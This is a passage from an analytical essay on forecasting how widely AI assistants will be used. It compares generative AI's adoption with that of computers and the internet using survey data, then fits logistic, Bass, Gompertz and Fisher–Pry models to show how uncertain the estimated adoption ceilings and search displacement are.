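A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by comparing the share of people who use each technology a given number of years after its launch. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made this comparison for the United States in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, and found that 39% used generative AI at work or elsewhere. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure. Appel and colleagues say that the internet needed around five years to reach the level that AI reached in two.

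The comparison is unusually careful because the questions about AI and computers are worded similarly. The figures for computers come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's main labour survey, which in 1984 began asking people whether they "[directly] use a computer" for their job. Bick and his co-authors modelled their questions on that survey and weighted their sample to match it. Many other comparisons set survey answers about AI against hardware sales or household counts.

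Generative AI spread faster than computers because people took it up much faster outside work. At work, the two spread at about the same rate. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, and in 2024, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Use outside work is the better guide to where people look for information.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes quarterly updates of the survey. Its series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* gives these figures for adults aged 18 to 64:

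| Quarter | Use generative AI for any purpose |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 44.6% |
| April–June 2025 | 51.9% |
| July–September 2025 | 54.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 61.8% |

The share of working-age adults using generative AI has grown by about ten percentage points a year without slowing, and it passed half in the spring of 2025. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, rose from 45.9% to 54.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

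The series begins at 44.6% for the quarter in which the original paper found 39%, so the two sets of figures can't be joined. Comparing the paper's 39% with the latest 62% gives a rise of about 22 points in under two years, while the consistent series gives 17. The survey also leaves out people aged 65 and over, which probably partly explains why its early 2026 figure of 57.9% is higher than Pew's 49% for all adults.

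### When the clock starts

The claim that AI reached 39% adoption in two years depends on counting from ChatGPT's release. Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the personal computer was IBM's 1981 model. The WIPO researchers count from invention, which for the personal computer was in 1973. The computer reached 20% adoption in 1984, three years after the first date and 11 years after the second.

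The choice of starting date is just as open for AI. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, considers whether to count from GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), from the type of neural network such models use, or from language models in general, which go back decades. If the count starts in 2020, AI took four years rather than two to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five, so its lead shrinks from three years to one.

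Comparing the spread of AI and the internet is unfair if AI's starting date is moved back to an early version that most of the public never used and the internet's is left unchanged. The WIPO data date the internet to 1983, long before it had a mass market. If adoption is measured from the first mass-market product, AI's starting date is 2022. If it is measured from invention, every technology starts earlier and AI has still spread faster, unless its start is dated to the first language models. The starting year therefore has a large effect on how much faster AI has spread, but much less effect on whether it has spread faster.

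Dating a technology from its first mass-market product also has weaknesses. Historians can identify that product only once they know which one succeeded, and this start date leaves out earlier years when people were already using something similar. The 1984 survey asked workers about any computer, so it probably counted some who used terminals connected to much older machines. That would make personal computers seem to have spread faster than they did.

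### Free access and occasional use

A household in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware to start using a computer, and later needed a modem and a contract with a service provider to use the internet. Bick and colleagues note that ChatGPT is free, or cheap for subscribers, and takes no technical expertise, which they suggest is one reason it spread faster. AI also spread faster partly because most of its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, which people had spent decades adopting.

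Forecasts of how many people will use AI assistants don't need to correct for this head start, because future users will have it too. But it makes trying a technology a weaker sign of depending on it. A family that had paid for a computer in 1984 had a reason to keep using it, while someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe last month counts as a user without having paid anything.

The St. Louis series measures only whether people use generative AI. The first version of the paper, excerpted on the website Digital Scholarship, also reported how often they use it. In August 2024, 39.4% of respondents used generative AI at all, about 32% had used it in the previous week and 10.6% had used it every day of that week. The share who used AI weekly was therefore already higher than the share who used the internet at all after two years, but the share who used AI daily was well below it. Frequency of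 use can't be compared across the technologies, because the early surveys of computer use had no equivalent questions.

More recent sources disagree about how many AI users use it regularly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which collects results from several surveys, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week and a quarter use it every day. If those shares apply to the 62% of working-age adults who used it in May 2026, about 55% of all working-age adults used it weekly and 15% daily. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how often they used AI for personal activities. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 21% used it daily, 16% weekly and 26% occasionally, while 38% never used it. On those figures, about two in five users used AI less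 than once a week.

NORC asked about "AI" in general, so its occasional users may include people who were thinking of a voice assistant or a phone feature. But both sets of results show that whether someone uses AI at all is a poor measure of whether they habitually use it to find information. NORC's figures also show regular use rising quickly. In April 2025, only 14% used AI daily and 51% never used it.

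### Comparing technologies at the same level of use

Comparing technologies by years since launch mixes how fast each one spread with the kinds of people it has reached. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, instead compares them at similar levels of use. For each of 35 European countries, Watanabe took the share of people aged 16 to 74 who had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. He then looked for the year when internet use in that country was closest to that share, and accepted the match if the two were within five percentage points.

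In sixteen countries, the share of people using generative AI in 2025 roughly matched the share using the internet in a year from 2003 to 2010. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025 and 36.6% used the internet in 2003.

Watanabe compared use at that point among people with high and low levels of education. The median gap between the two groups was 28.6 points for generative AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The gap in points was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries, and the ratio between the groups was smaller in 13. The size of the difference between the technologies is uncertain. When Watanabe used matches that took better account of the rising number of graduates, the gap for AI was typically 10 to 11 points smaller than the gap for the internet, instead of about 28, and the result for ratios did not hold in several of the checks.

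Early growth in internet use came mostly from educated people, and later growth depended on everyone else. If AI has already reached a larger share of less educated people than the internet had at the same level of overall use, it may face fewer barriers to further growth. But in four of the countries, people with little completed education used AI more than the population as a whole, probably because many of them were teenagers still at school. Their use is weak evidence of how readily older people who left school early will adopt AI.

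The 16 countries also leave out most of northern and western Europe, where internet use had already passed the level AI use reached in 2025 when the Eurostat figures began. Watanabe did not compare speeds of adoption. A forecaster could use the same matches to see how many years internet use then took to go from a third of the population to a half or three quarters. Those times would be more useful than any adoption lag for a technology that has already arrived.

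### Whether adoption is getting faster

The studies of countries agree that newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Lags shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn add that the trend cannot continue forever. The internet, invented in 1983, had a lag of about six years. If AI is treated as an invention of 2022, the trend would shorten that lag by about 17 years, giving an impossible lag of about minus 11 years.

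Part of the acceleration may come from the data's end date, because countries that a technology has not yet reached are left out of its average lag. The WIPO series for mobile networks stop in 2023 and date 4G to 2009, so no country could show a 4G lag of more than 14 years, while lags for mechanical spindles run to almost 180. The effect is probably small for 4G, whose median lag was three years, but it could be larger for other recent technologies.

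The same problem is more serious in comparisons of households. Epoch AI took a well-known graph of American household technologies, from electricity to the internet, and measured how long each needed to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of homes. The fitted time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. But the data end in 2005, and the fit includes only technologies that had reached 70% by then. A technology from 1990 was included only if it reached 70% within 15 years, while one from 1900 had a century. The internet was left out because it had not yet reached 70%. Epoch AI acknowledges a selection bias but thinks it has little effect on its conclusions.

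The time to reach the first 10% of households shows no clear trend. A forecaster who had extended these trends in 2022 would have expected ChatGPT to take about eight years to reach 10% and ten and a half to reach 30%. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of the US population used it weekly in just under two years, and 30% did about six months later. Even taken at face value, the general acceleration in adoption does not explain how quickly AI spread.

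Whether people come to rely on technologies more quickly than they once did is a different question, and these studies can't settle it for rich countries. Fink and colleagues measure how intensively countries use new technologies relative to the average of advanced economies, so the trend for advanced economies as a group has to be zero. Their finding of no change over two centuries therefore doesn't support their conclusion that these economies have consistently made full use of new technologies. Comin and Mestieri, whose method they follow, note in a footnote that the method fixes this trend at zero.

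### Which past technologies to compare

The table below applies several reference classes to AI, with 2022 as the starting year for each. The first three rows use WIPO's estimates, the fourth uses Epoch AI's trend, and the last uses the home computer figure from Appel and her co-authors.

| Past cases | Years | Resulting date | What the years measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 technologies since 1779 | 41 | 2063 | Arrival in the average country |
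| Technologies since 2000, as summarised | 15 | 2037 | Arrival in the average country |
| 3G and 4G only | 5 | 2027 | Arrival of network coverage |
| US household technologies, trend to 2022 | 12 | 2034 | Use in half of homes |
| Personal computers in the US | 20 | 2042 | A computer in most homes |

The dates in the table are up to 36 years apart. Only the last two rows concern majority use, and AI has already spread faster than either implies, since half of working-age Americans used it in 2025.

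Most of the 31 technologies in the widest class have little in common with AI assistants. Spindles, steel furnaces and fertiliser spread as firms and farms invested in them. Electricity needed power lines, and Appel and her co-authors note that it took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, about twice as much as differences between countries. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to any one technology. Computers and mobile phones are closer to AI assistants, but people still had to buy a device.

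For a forecast of weekly use, the best reference class is free services that people reach through devices they already own, such as search engines, social networks and messaging apps. ChatGPT grew fast even compared with these, reaching 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI could find only two plausible cases of faster growth, the mobile game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads. However, user counts make later products look faster because more people are online when they launch, so the share of a population using a service is a fairer measure. Early growth is also weak evidence of use years later, since a mobile game can collect 100 million downloads without becoming a lasting habit for most of the people who download it.

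A forecast about the main source of information needs cases in which a new source overtook an old one, as television did for news. Radio, search engines and social media may also qualify, at least for some kinds of information and some age groups. An average of their timings would mean little because there are so few cases, and they differ in what people had to buy, how much the new source offered that the old one lacked, and how completely it replaced the old one. A forecaster therefore has to look at how each change happened, including what share of people kept their old habits after the new medium was in nearly every home.

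## Fitting growth curves to early data

A forecaster can fit a curve to survey figures on the use of AI assistants and extend it, rather than borrow timings from older technologies. The path of a technology's use over time is its diffusion curve, which often looks like a stretched S. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few potential users remain. The level at which the curve flattens out is its ceiling, and the point at which use grows fastest is its inflection point.

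A curve with a ceiling of 40% never reaches a majority, however fast it rises. Any forecast of when most people will use assistants therefore depends on the ceiling, and early figures contain very little information about it.

### The logistic curve

According to Fink and colleagues, research on diffusion curves began with the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 examined how hybrid corn seed spread across the American Midwest. The share of corn land planted with the new seed followed a path close to a logistic curve:

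Y = K / (1 + e^−(h + rt))

Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t. K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and h sets the curve's timing, with a larger h moving the whole curve earlier. Regions can differ in any of these, so farmers in one may start later, switch more slowly once they start, or stop at a lower share of their land.

Growth at any moment is rY(1 − Y/K), where Y is the share of people using the technology and K is its ceiling. When few people have adopted, Y/K is close to zero and use grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, r. The term in brackets shrinks as use approaches the ceiling. The curve is symmetric, so growth in percentage points peaks when Y is half of K.

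To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster can rearrange the formula as ln[Y/(K − Y)] = h + rt, which is a straight line over time, then try different values of K to see which puts the data on a line. The points bend upwards if K is too low and downwards if it is too high. Software does much the same by searching for the values of K, r and h that leave the smallest errors.

This works well when the curve is nearly complete. Early on, Y is tiny compared with K, so the left-hand side is almost exactly ln Y − ln K. Changing K then moves every point up or down by the same amount, so a ceiling of 30% gives as straight a line as one of 90%.

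Economists explain the S shape in several ways, which have different implications for the ceiling. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology after learning about it from those who already use it, so the ceiling is everyone who would want it once they knew about it. In rank models, people know about the technology but differ in how much they would gain from it, and each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost, so a better or cheaper product raises the ceiling. Rank models seem to describe non-users of AI assistants better, at least in the United States, where many of them say they aren't interested.

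### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the other standard model in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that have followed. The original equation is:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and the remaining share, 1 − F, adopts at a rate of p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest, so qF grows as more people adopt.

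Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.4 per year. At launch, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have adopted, the rate for the other half is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 23% a year.

Solving the equation gives the share at any time after launch:

F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^−(p+q)t)

Multiplying F by m, the eventual number of adopters, gives the number who have adopted so far. New adoption peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). In the example, this is six years after launch, when 46% of eventual adopters have the product. If p is close to zero, the Bass curve approaches a logistic curve, where new adoption peaks when half of eventual adopters have the product.

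Estimating the model means finding p, q and m. If S is the number of adopters so far, multiplying out the equation gives new adopters per period as pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S². A forecaster can fit this parabola to past sales and calculate p, q and m from its three coefficients. Many researchers now fit the equation's solution directly, using nonlinear least squares or maximum likelihood. Either way, most of the information about m comes from the S² term, which is negligible until a substantial share of the market has adopted.

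The Bass model describes a one-off event, such as buying a first television, but people who use an AI assistant weekly can stop. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension that subtracts the adopters who give up in each period, a fraction μ of the current total. When p is negligible, use then levels off at m(1 − μ/q) instead of m. If μ were a fifth of q, for example, use would settle at 80% of m. Survey figures on weekly reach can't separate adoption from abandonment, since a level of 60% could mean that 60% of people tried assistants and kept using them, or that many more tried them and some stopped.

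### A ceiling from three surveys

In the Reuters Institute surveys, the share of people using AI assistants weekly averaged 18% across six countries in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so these three figures are just enough to determine the curve.

The calculation uses the reciprocal of the logistic formula. The gap between 1/Y and 1/K shrinks by the same proportion in every equal interval of time. For three equally spaced figures a, b and c, this means that

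(1/a − 1/K)(1/c − 1/K) = (1/b − 1/K)²

and solving for K gives

K = (2abc − b²(a + c)) / (ac − b²)

For weekly use, the numerator is 62,424 − 79,764 = −17,340 and the denominator is 918 − 1,156 = −238, so the ceiling is about 73%. The curve would reach 63% at the next survey and 69% at the one after that. Its inflection point is at about 36%, shortly after the 2025 survey.

The curve passes exactly through all three figures because it has three unknowns, which can be set to match almost any three figures if percentage growth is slowing. The exact fit is therefore no evidence that the curve is right. Testing it would take at least a fourth figure.

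The formula is also less informative than it looks. If use rises by the same number of points in both intervals, the ceiling is always twice the middle figure. Had the 2026 survey found 50%, use would have grown by 16 points each time, and the ceiling would have been 68%, or twice 34%. The survey's actual figure was one point higher, which raises the ceiling by almost five points.

The table shows how the ceiling changes when one of the three figures moves by two points, a difference that Simon and colleagues consider too small to matter.

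| Figure changed | Ceiling if it is two points lower | Ceiling if it is two points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (18%) | 65% | 94% |
| 2025 (34%) | 112% | 62% |
| 2026 (51%) | 64% | 85% |

The middle figure affects the fitted ceiling most. If the true share in 2025 was 32%, the fitted ceiling exceeds 100% of the population. If all three surveys were off by two points in the directions that change the ceiling most, it could be as low as 54%, or there could be no ceiling at all. Errors that large in all three are unlikely, since each average covers about 12,000 people and random sampling error alone would be about one point. But changing the last figure by just one point would move the ceiling to 68% or 79%.

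The same formula gives a ceiling of about 52% for getting information, based on figures of 11%, 24% and 38%. This curve would barely pass half the population, and only after the 2028 survey. If the 2026 figure were 36% instead of 38%, the ceiling would be 45%, and most people would never use an assistant every week to get information.

For news, the logistic curve through the published shares of 3%, 6% and 9% has a ceiling of 12%, but rounding alone can overturn this result. Shares of 3.4%, 5.6% and 9.4% would round to the same figures, and they grow by 65% in the first interval and 68% in the second. Because their percentage growth does not slow, no logistic curve with a ceiling fits them.

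A logistic curve fitted to the St. Louis Fed's figures for working-age Americans in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 has a ceiling of about 102%. Taken alone, that would imply that nearly all working-age Americans will use AI, whereas the six-country average would imply that more than a quarter of people will not. A higher ceiling is plausible for the St. Louis Fed's series because it covers younger people in one country and counts even occasional users.

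### Choosing another curve

Fitting a logistic curve assumes that growth is symmetric, but some technologies rise quickly and then take a long time to win over the remaining users. The Gompertz curve, Y = K e^(−g e^(−rt)), where g places the curve in time, allows for this. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) lists it among the classical S-curves. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which comes at about 37% of the ceiling instead of the logistic curve's 50%, so more of the growth happens after that point.

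Three equally spaced figures also determine a Gompertz curve. Applied to the same survey results, it gives much higher ceilings.

| Weekly use | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any purpose | 18%, 34%, 51% | 73% | 104% |
| Getting information | 11%, 24%, 38% | 52% | 73% |
| Getting news | 3%, 6%, 9% | 12% | 16% |

Both curves pass exactly through the data, so we can't tell from the surveys which is better. Their near-term forecasts are also close. For weekly use, the logistic curve gives 63% at the next survey and the Gompertz curve 66%, a difference that survey error could easily hide. For getting information, the Gompertz curve reaches about half of the population at the next survey, a year or more before the logistic curve does.

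Curve-fitting is more useful for forecasting next year's figure than the ceiling. Nearly any smooth curve through recent figures produces a similar forecast one step ahead, but the ceiling depends largely on which curve the forecaster chose. A straight line would work about as well for the next survey, for which it predicts 68%, but it would pass 100% a few years later.

### How many adopters a forecaster needs

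*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves how long a forecaster must wait to learn the ceiling on adoption, even if the forecaster knows that the Bass model is exactly right and sees every adoption as it happens.

Suppose that N people will eventually adopt a product, m have done so already, and the only data are the waiting times between adoptions. Baek and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the strength of imitation and the rate at which people adopt independently at launch. The waiting times then depend on N only through the share of the N people who have not yet adopted. After 100 adoptions, that share is 99.99% if N is one million and 99.995% if N is two million. Because waiting times vary at random, a forecaster could not use them to tell which market size is correct.

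Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. While adopters are a small part of the market, the kth adoption carries information of about k²/N⁴ about the market size N, so the first m adoptions together carry about m³/(3N⁴). By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate of N is at least one divided by this total, or about 3N⁴/m³. Dividing by N² gives a minimum relative squared error of about 3N²/m³.

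The error in the estimate of N, the eventual number of adopters, stays large until m, the number so far, is well above N^(2/3). If one million people will eventually adopt a product, N^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the market. With 30,000 adopters, even the best possible unbiased estimate of N has a typical error of about a third. With 100,000, the error falls to about 5%.

Reaching one per cent of the market can take a long time. When adoption spreads by imitation, early growth is close to exponential, so the time needed to reach a given number of adopters is roughly proportional to the logarithm of that number. In a market of N people, the first N^(2/3) adoptions therefore take about two thirds of the time to the peak in new adoption. For a market of one million, N^(2/3) is 10,000 people, or one per cent. The wait is shorter when many people adopt independently.

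Baek and colleagues tested the theory on 100 randomly chosen Amazon products, each with more than four years of reviews and over 100 reviews by its fourth year. They used weekly review counts as a stand-in for sales. They fitted the Bass model to longer and longer parts of each product's history and compared the estimated ceiling with the one from the full history. The errors were at least as large as the theoretical minimum and shrank at about the predicted rate as reviews accumulated. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the full-history ceiling was also an estimate, and not every buyer writes a review.

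Another of their tests used a related model of epidemics, in which the unknown ceiling is the number of people who could fall ill. The data were records of doctor visits for flu-like illness in ten American regions. Two thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half of the forecasts of the peak's size were wrong by more than 50%. Even at the peak, about 40% were that far out. When the researchers gave the model the eventual size of the epidemic, just over 10% of the forecasts at the two-thirds mark were wrong by more than 50%, so nearly all the difficulty came from not knowing the ceiling.

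### Why the limit no longer holds AI forecasts back

AI assistants passed this threshold of N^(2/3) adopters long ago. If the potential market, N, were all eight billion people in the world, the threshold would be four million, and more than a billion people now use AI. If the model were exactly right and every adoption date were on record, the minimum error in the estimated ceiling would be well below 1%.

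Neither condition holds. No public record shows when each person started using an assistant, so a forecaster has to work from a few surveys. The calculations above show how much an error of one or two percentage points matters when there are only three surveys. A poll of 2,000 people in each country doesn't become more precise because assistants have a billion users.

The ceiling can also move. The Bass and logistic formulas treat it as constant, but people deciding whether to use an assistant weekly in 2026 are judging a different product from the one available in 2024. If each year's improvements attract people who would never have used the earlier versions, the three surveys are points on three different curves, and 73% is not the ceiling of any of them.

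In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model each technology as growing logistically towards a ceiling that rises when related technologies develop, so growth can resume after a plateau. They point to computer chips, whose clock speeds levelled off while the number of transistors kept rising because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip. Their work is theoretical and doesn't estimate the ceiling for the use of AI assistants.

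A 1987 variant of the Bass model, which Langrené and colleagues also describe, treats successive generations of a product separately. Each new generation adds its own potential users and takes some from the previous one. This better fits assistants whose makers release new versions several times a year. But the model needs an estimate of how many additional users each generation will attract, and a forecaster in 2026 has no data on the versions of 2028.

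A moving ceiling can also fall. If a company started charging for a free assistant, or people came to trust its answers less, fewer people would want to use it each week. A logistic curve can't represent a fall in use.

### Forecasts that missed

Fitted ceilings are often too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien found in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) that the estimated ceiling tends to be close to the number of people who have already adopted by the end of the data. The estimate usually rises as more data come in. Earlier researchers had blamed unstable ceilings on their estimation methods and proposed corrections, but Baek and colleagues argue that the instability is fundamental, because early data don't contain enough information to determine the ceiling.

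The news figures may show this bias, since the logistic curve fitted to them levels off at 12%, only three percentage points above the latest result. Refitting the curve after each new survey may well raise that ceiling.

Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, compared forecasting models using records of every household in Austin, Texas, that installed solar panels between 2004 and 2013. They fitted each model to the first 33 quarters and forecast the number of new adopters in each of the next five. The Bass model's forecasts were wrong by 47% on average. Their own model, which simulates each household's decision from its costs, its savings and the number of neighbours who already have panels, was wrong by 16%.

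Souyris and colleagues say the Bass model failed because the data were too early to form an S-curve. Their quarterly estimates, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046, support this. With those values, new installations would peak about 96 quarters (24 years) after the start, and the data covered only about a third of that time.

The Bass model also used less information, because its only input was the total number of installations. It left out panel prices and the city's rebates, both of which changed over the period. But data on individual households was not enough by itself. A model that used this data but assumed people never consider waiting for a better price was wrong by 43%, nearly as much as the Bass model.

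The 16% figure probably understates the household model's error, because the researchers chose that model from many versions by comparing their errors on the same five quarters. This selection doesn't affect the Bass model's 47% error. That error came from forecasting little more than a year ahead, and forecasts of a ceiling reach much further.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with e-books, whose growth stopped well below the level they expected. Amazon released its Kindle e-reader in 2007, and e-book sales multiplied over the next few years. In June 2014 the consultancy PwC forecast that British consumers would be spending more on e-books than on printed books by 2018. It expected spending on print to fall by more than a third and e-book spending to nearly triple to about £1 billion, which would have required e-book sales to grow by more than 20% a year.

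E-book sales were already levelling off. In the United States, e-books made up about a fifth of publishers' sales of general books in 2014, roughly the same share as a few years earlier, and their sales fell in 2015. In Britain, the Publishers Association reported that consumer e-book sales fell by 17% in 2016. In 2018, when e-books had been predicted to overtake print, print was still far ahead.

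Publishers' figures overstate the decline because they leave out many e-books self-published through Amazon. Large publishers had also raised their e-book prices after new contracts with Amazon let them set the prices. But adding the missing sales would not have put e-books ahead of print, and the forecast was wrong partly because it did not anticipate the higher prices. Later e-book sales depended on commercial decisions that no one could have predicted from past sales.

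The early growth in e-books also came from unusual customers. Many of the people who switched first read a great deal of crime, romance and other genre fiction, so they gained most from cheap books that took up no space. People who buy a few books a year, often as presents, have much less reason to switch. The sales curve up to 2012 fit the heavy readers well, but it was little help in predicting how many occasional buyers would switch.

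AI assistants may have a similar divide between people who already use them for information and the large group who say they aren't interested. A reader in 2010 had to buy a device to get much out of e-books, while an assistant is free. That makes it easier for people to start using an assistant, but not more likely that they will keep using it.

### Adding outside information

The limit that Baek and colleagues proved applies only to unbiased estimates made from the adoption record alone. A forecaster who has other information about the ceiling can do better, as their work on COVID-19 shows. In spring 2020 they needed forecasts for parts of the United States where the epidemic had just begun. They estimated the eventual number of reported infections in regions where new cases had already peaked, then used characteristics such as age, household size and the prevalence of other diseases to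 extend those estimates to regions at an earlier stage. This gave much better forecasts than fitting each region's own curve when the target date was far off, and about equally good ones when it was close.

An equivalent forecast for AI assistants would use countries or age groups in which weekly use had already levelled off, but it is not clear that any have. The American working-age series is still rising, and apparent plateaus can be misleading. The Digital News Report found flat news use in the United States and three other rich countries, which a forecaster could have taken as a sign that these markets had reached their ceiling, but within months Pew found clear growth among Americans.

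There are other ways to limit the range of possible ceilings:

- The share of people who are online gives an upper limit, because someone without an internet connection can't open an assistant. In rich countries this excludes very little.
- Non-users' own expectations suggest a lower figure, about three fifths of American adults on the results of Pew's February survey. But Pew asked only about the next twelve months, and people are often wrong about what they will do.
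- The final level reached by an earlier technology can serve as a starting estimate, although the e-book forecast would have looked reasonable to anyone who had chosen digital music for comparison.

Each of these replaces a guess about the shape of the curve with a guess about something else. They help only if the outside information is better than the adoption record, and a badly chosen comparison can make the forecast less accurate even as it looks more precise.

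The other remedy is to publish a range, but one based on survey error alone would be too narrow. For weekly use, changing the 2026 figure by two points in either direction gives logistic ceilings from 64% to 85%, which excludes the Gompertz result. A more realistic range would cover several curves and errors in all three surveys, and would run from just over half of the population to everyone. That range suggests that a majority will use assistants weekly, but it is too wide to settle whether they will become universal. It is uncertain whether even a majority will use them every week to get information.

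Forecasts for the next survey can be much narrower. If the 2026 figure was off by up to two points, the logistic curve gives 58% to 68% for weekly use, a range that includes the Gompertz curve's 66%. The two curves should be easier to tell apart at the survey after next, when the logistic curve gives 69% and the Gompertz curve 78%.

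## How a new medium takes use from an old one

Growth curves for AI assistants don't show what happens to search engines, news sites or reference works, partly because people can ask an assistant things they would never have bothered to look up. Suppose a group of people ask a search engine 100 questions a week. Two years later they ask 140 questions a week, 100 to the search engine and 40 to an assistant. The assistant's share has risen from zero to 29%, but people use the search engine as much as before.

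The assistant may still have displaced some searches. If these people would otherwise be making 110 searches by now, it has displaced 10, or one for every four questions they asked it. The 110 has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how many searches they would have made without the assistant.

### The Fisher–Pry model

The best-known model of substitution leaves that estimate out. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, treated a new technology as a competitor for a job that an older one already does. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) gives synthetic and natural rubber, and plastic and leather, as examples. If f is the new technology's share of the combined total, the old one has the remaining 1 − f, and the new share grows at the rate

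df/dt = k f(1 − f)

where k is a constant. This is the logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%. Rearranging it gives

ln[f/(1 − f)] = k(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which the two shares are equal. The ratio f/(1 − f) is simply the new technology's use divided by the old one's. As *Killer Technologies* (2019) explains, plotting this ratio on a logarithmic scale against time gives a straight line.

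Suppose people put one question to an assistant for every 16 they type into a search engine, and the ratio doubles every year.

| Year | Assistant questions per search | Log of the ratio | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | −2.77 | 6% |
| 1 | 1/8 | −2.08 | 11% |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 3 | 1/2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.39 | 80% |

If a new channel starts with 6% of use and the ratio of its share to the old channel's doubles every year, its share gains five percentage points in the first year and 17 in the fourth, but the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.69 every year. Because the logarithm follows a straight line, two early observations are enough to project the year in which the channels draw level. Fisher and Pry reported that this model fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

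A forecaster who uses Fisher and Pry's model doesn't need to estimate a ceiling, the step that made the growth curves so unreliable, because the model assumes that the new technology eventually replaces the old one completely. The slope is still uncertain. In the Datos panel of American desktop users, AI tools accounted for 1.65% of events in early 2026 in the quarterly series and 0.93% in the monthly one, against about 10.2% for traditional search. The quarterly share had grown by about 25% in a year, and at that rate AI would match search in 2034. The monthly share had doubled in about 14 months, and at that rate AI would match search in 2030.

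A more basic problem is that the Fisher–Pry model assumes each use goes to one channel or the other. That is reasonable for materials, since a manufacturer who makes a shoe from plastic doesn't also make it from leather. But someone who asks ChatGPT a question may also check the answer on Google, and may have asked only because asking was easy. On the desktops in the Datos panel, traditional search barely lost share during 2025. The ratio of AI to search rose almost entirely because AI use grew, so a Fisher–Pry plot would show a substitution under way even if nobody had searched less.

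*Killer Technologies* describes a theory that an established technology improves when a newer one threatens to replace it. Google's AI summaries fit this theory and may slow the switch to assistants.

Other models allow for partial substitution. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* sets out one with two equations, in which each technology has the market size it would reach if it had no competitor. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the older technology eventually settles at

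N₁ = K₁ − aN₂

where K₁ is its use without competition, N₂ is use of the newer technology, and a is the number of old uses lost for each new one. If a is zero, the new technology displaces nothing. In the example of the 110 searches, a is 0.25. A forecast of displacement therefore needs a value for a, which is likely to differ from one kind of question to another.

### Media that serve the same purpose

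Media researchers study the same problem by asking why people use a medium. In *Television and the Child* (1958), Hilde Himmelweit, Abraham Oppenheim and Pamela Vince compared English children who had television at home with similar children who did not. The children with television listened to the radio less, went to the cinema less and read fewer comics. Their book reading dipped and then recovered. Himmelweit and her colleagues concluded that television displaced activities that met the same needs less well and had little effect on others. Later writers developed this into displacement theory, which holds that a new medium takes use from an old one only where it serves the same purpose better.

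On this view, an old medium can survive for decades on the purposes it still serves best. But the theory is easy to over-apply, because after people have abandoned a medium, a researcher can always claim that it served the same purpose as its replacement. To make a forecast, the researcher has to identify beforehand which purposes overlap.

It is hard to test whether a new medium takes use from an old one, because people who like news tend to use every source of it. The economist Matthew Gentzkow dealt with this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (2007), which asked whether the *Washington Post*'s website took readers from its print edition. He used a survey of about 16,000 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003. People who read the website were more likely to read the print edition too, and a simple analysis suggested that the website was adding about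 $10.5 million a year to print profits.

Someone who follows the news closely might read both a newspaper and its website, even if each made the other less necessary. To separate a steady taste for news from the effect of one edition on the other, Gentzkow used differences in how easily people could get online, such as whether they had internet access at work or a fast connection at home. Easier access makes the website more convenient without making anyone keener on newspapers. Gentzkow also used survey answers about what people had read in the past day and in the past five weekdays, which helped to separate the two.

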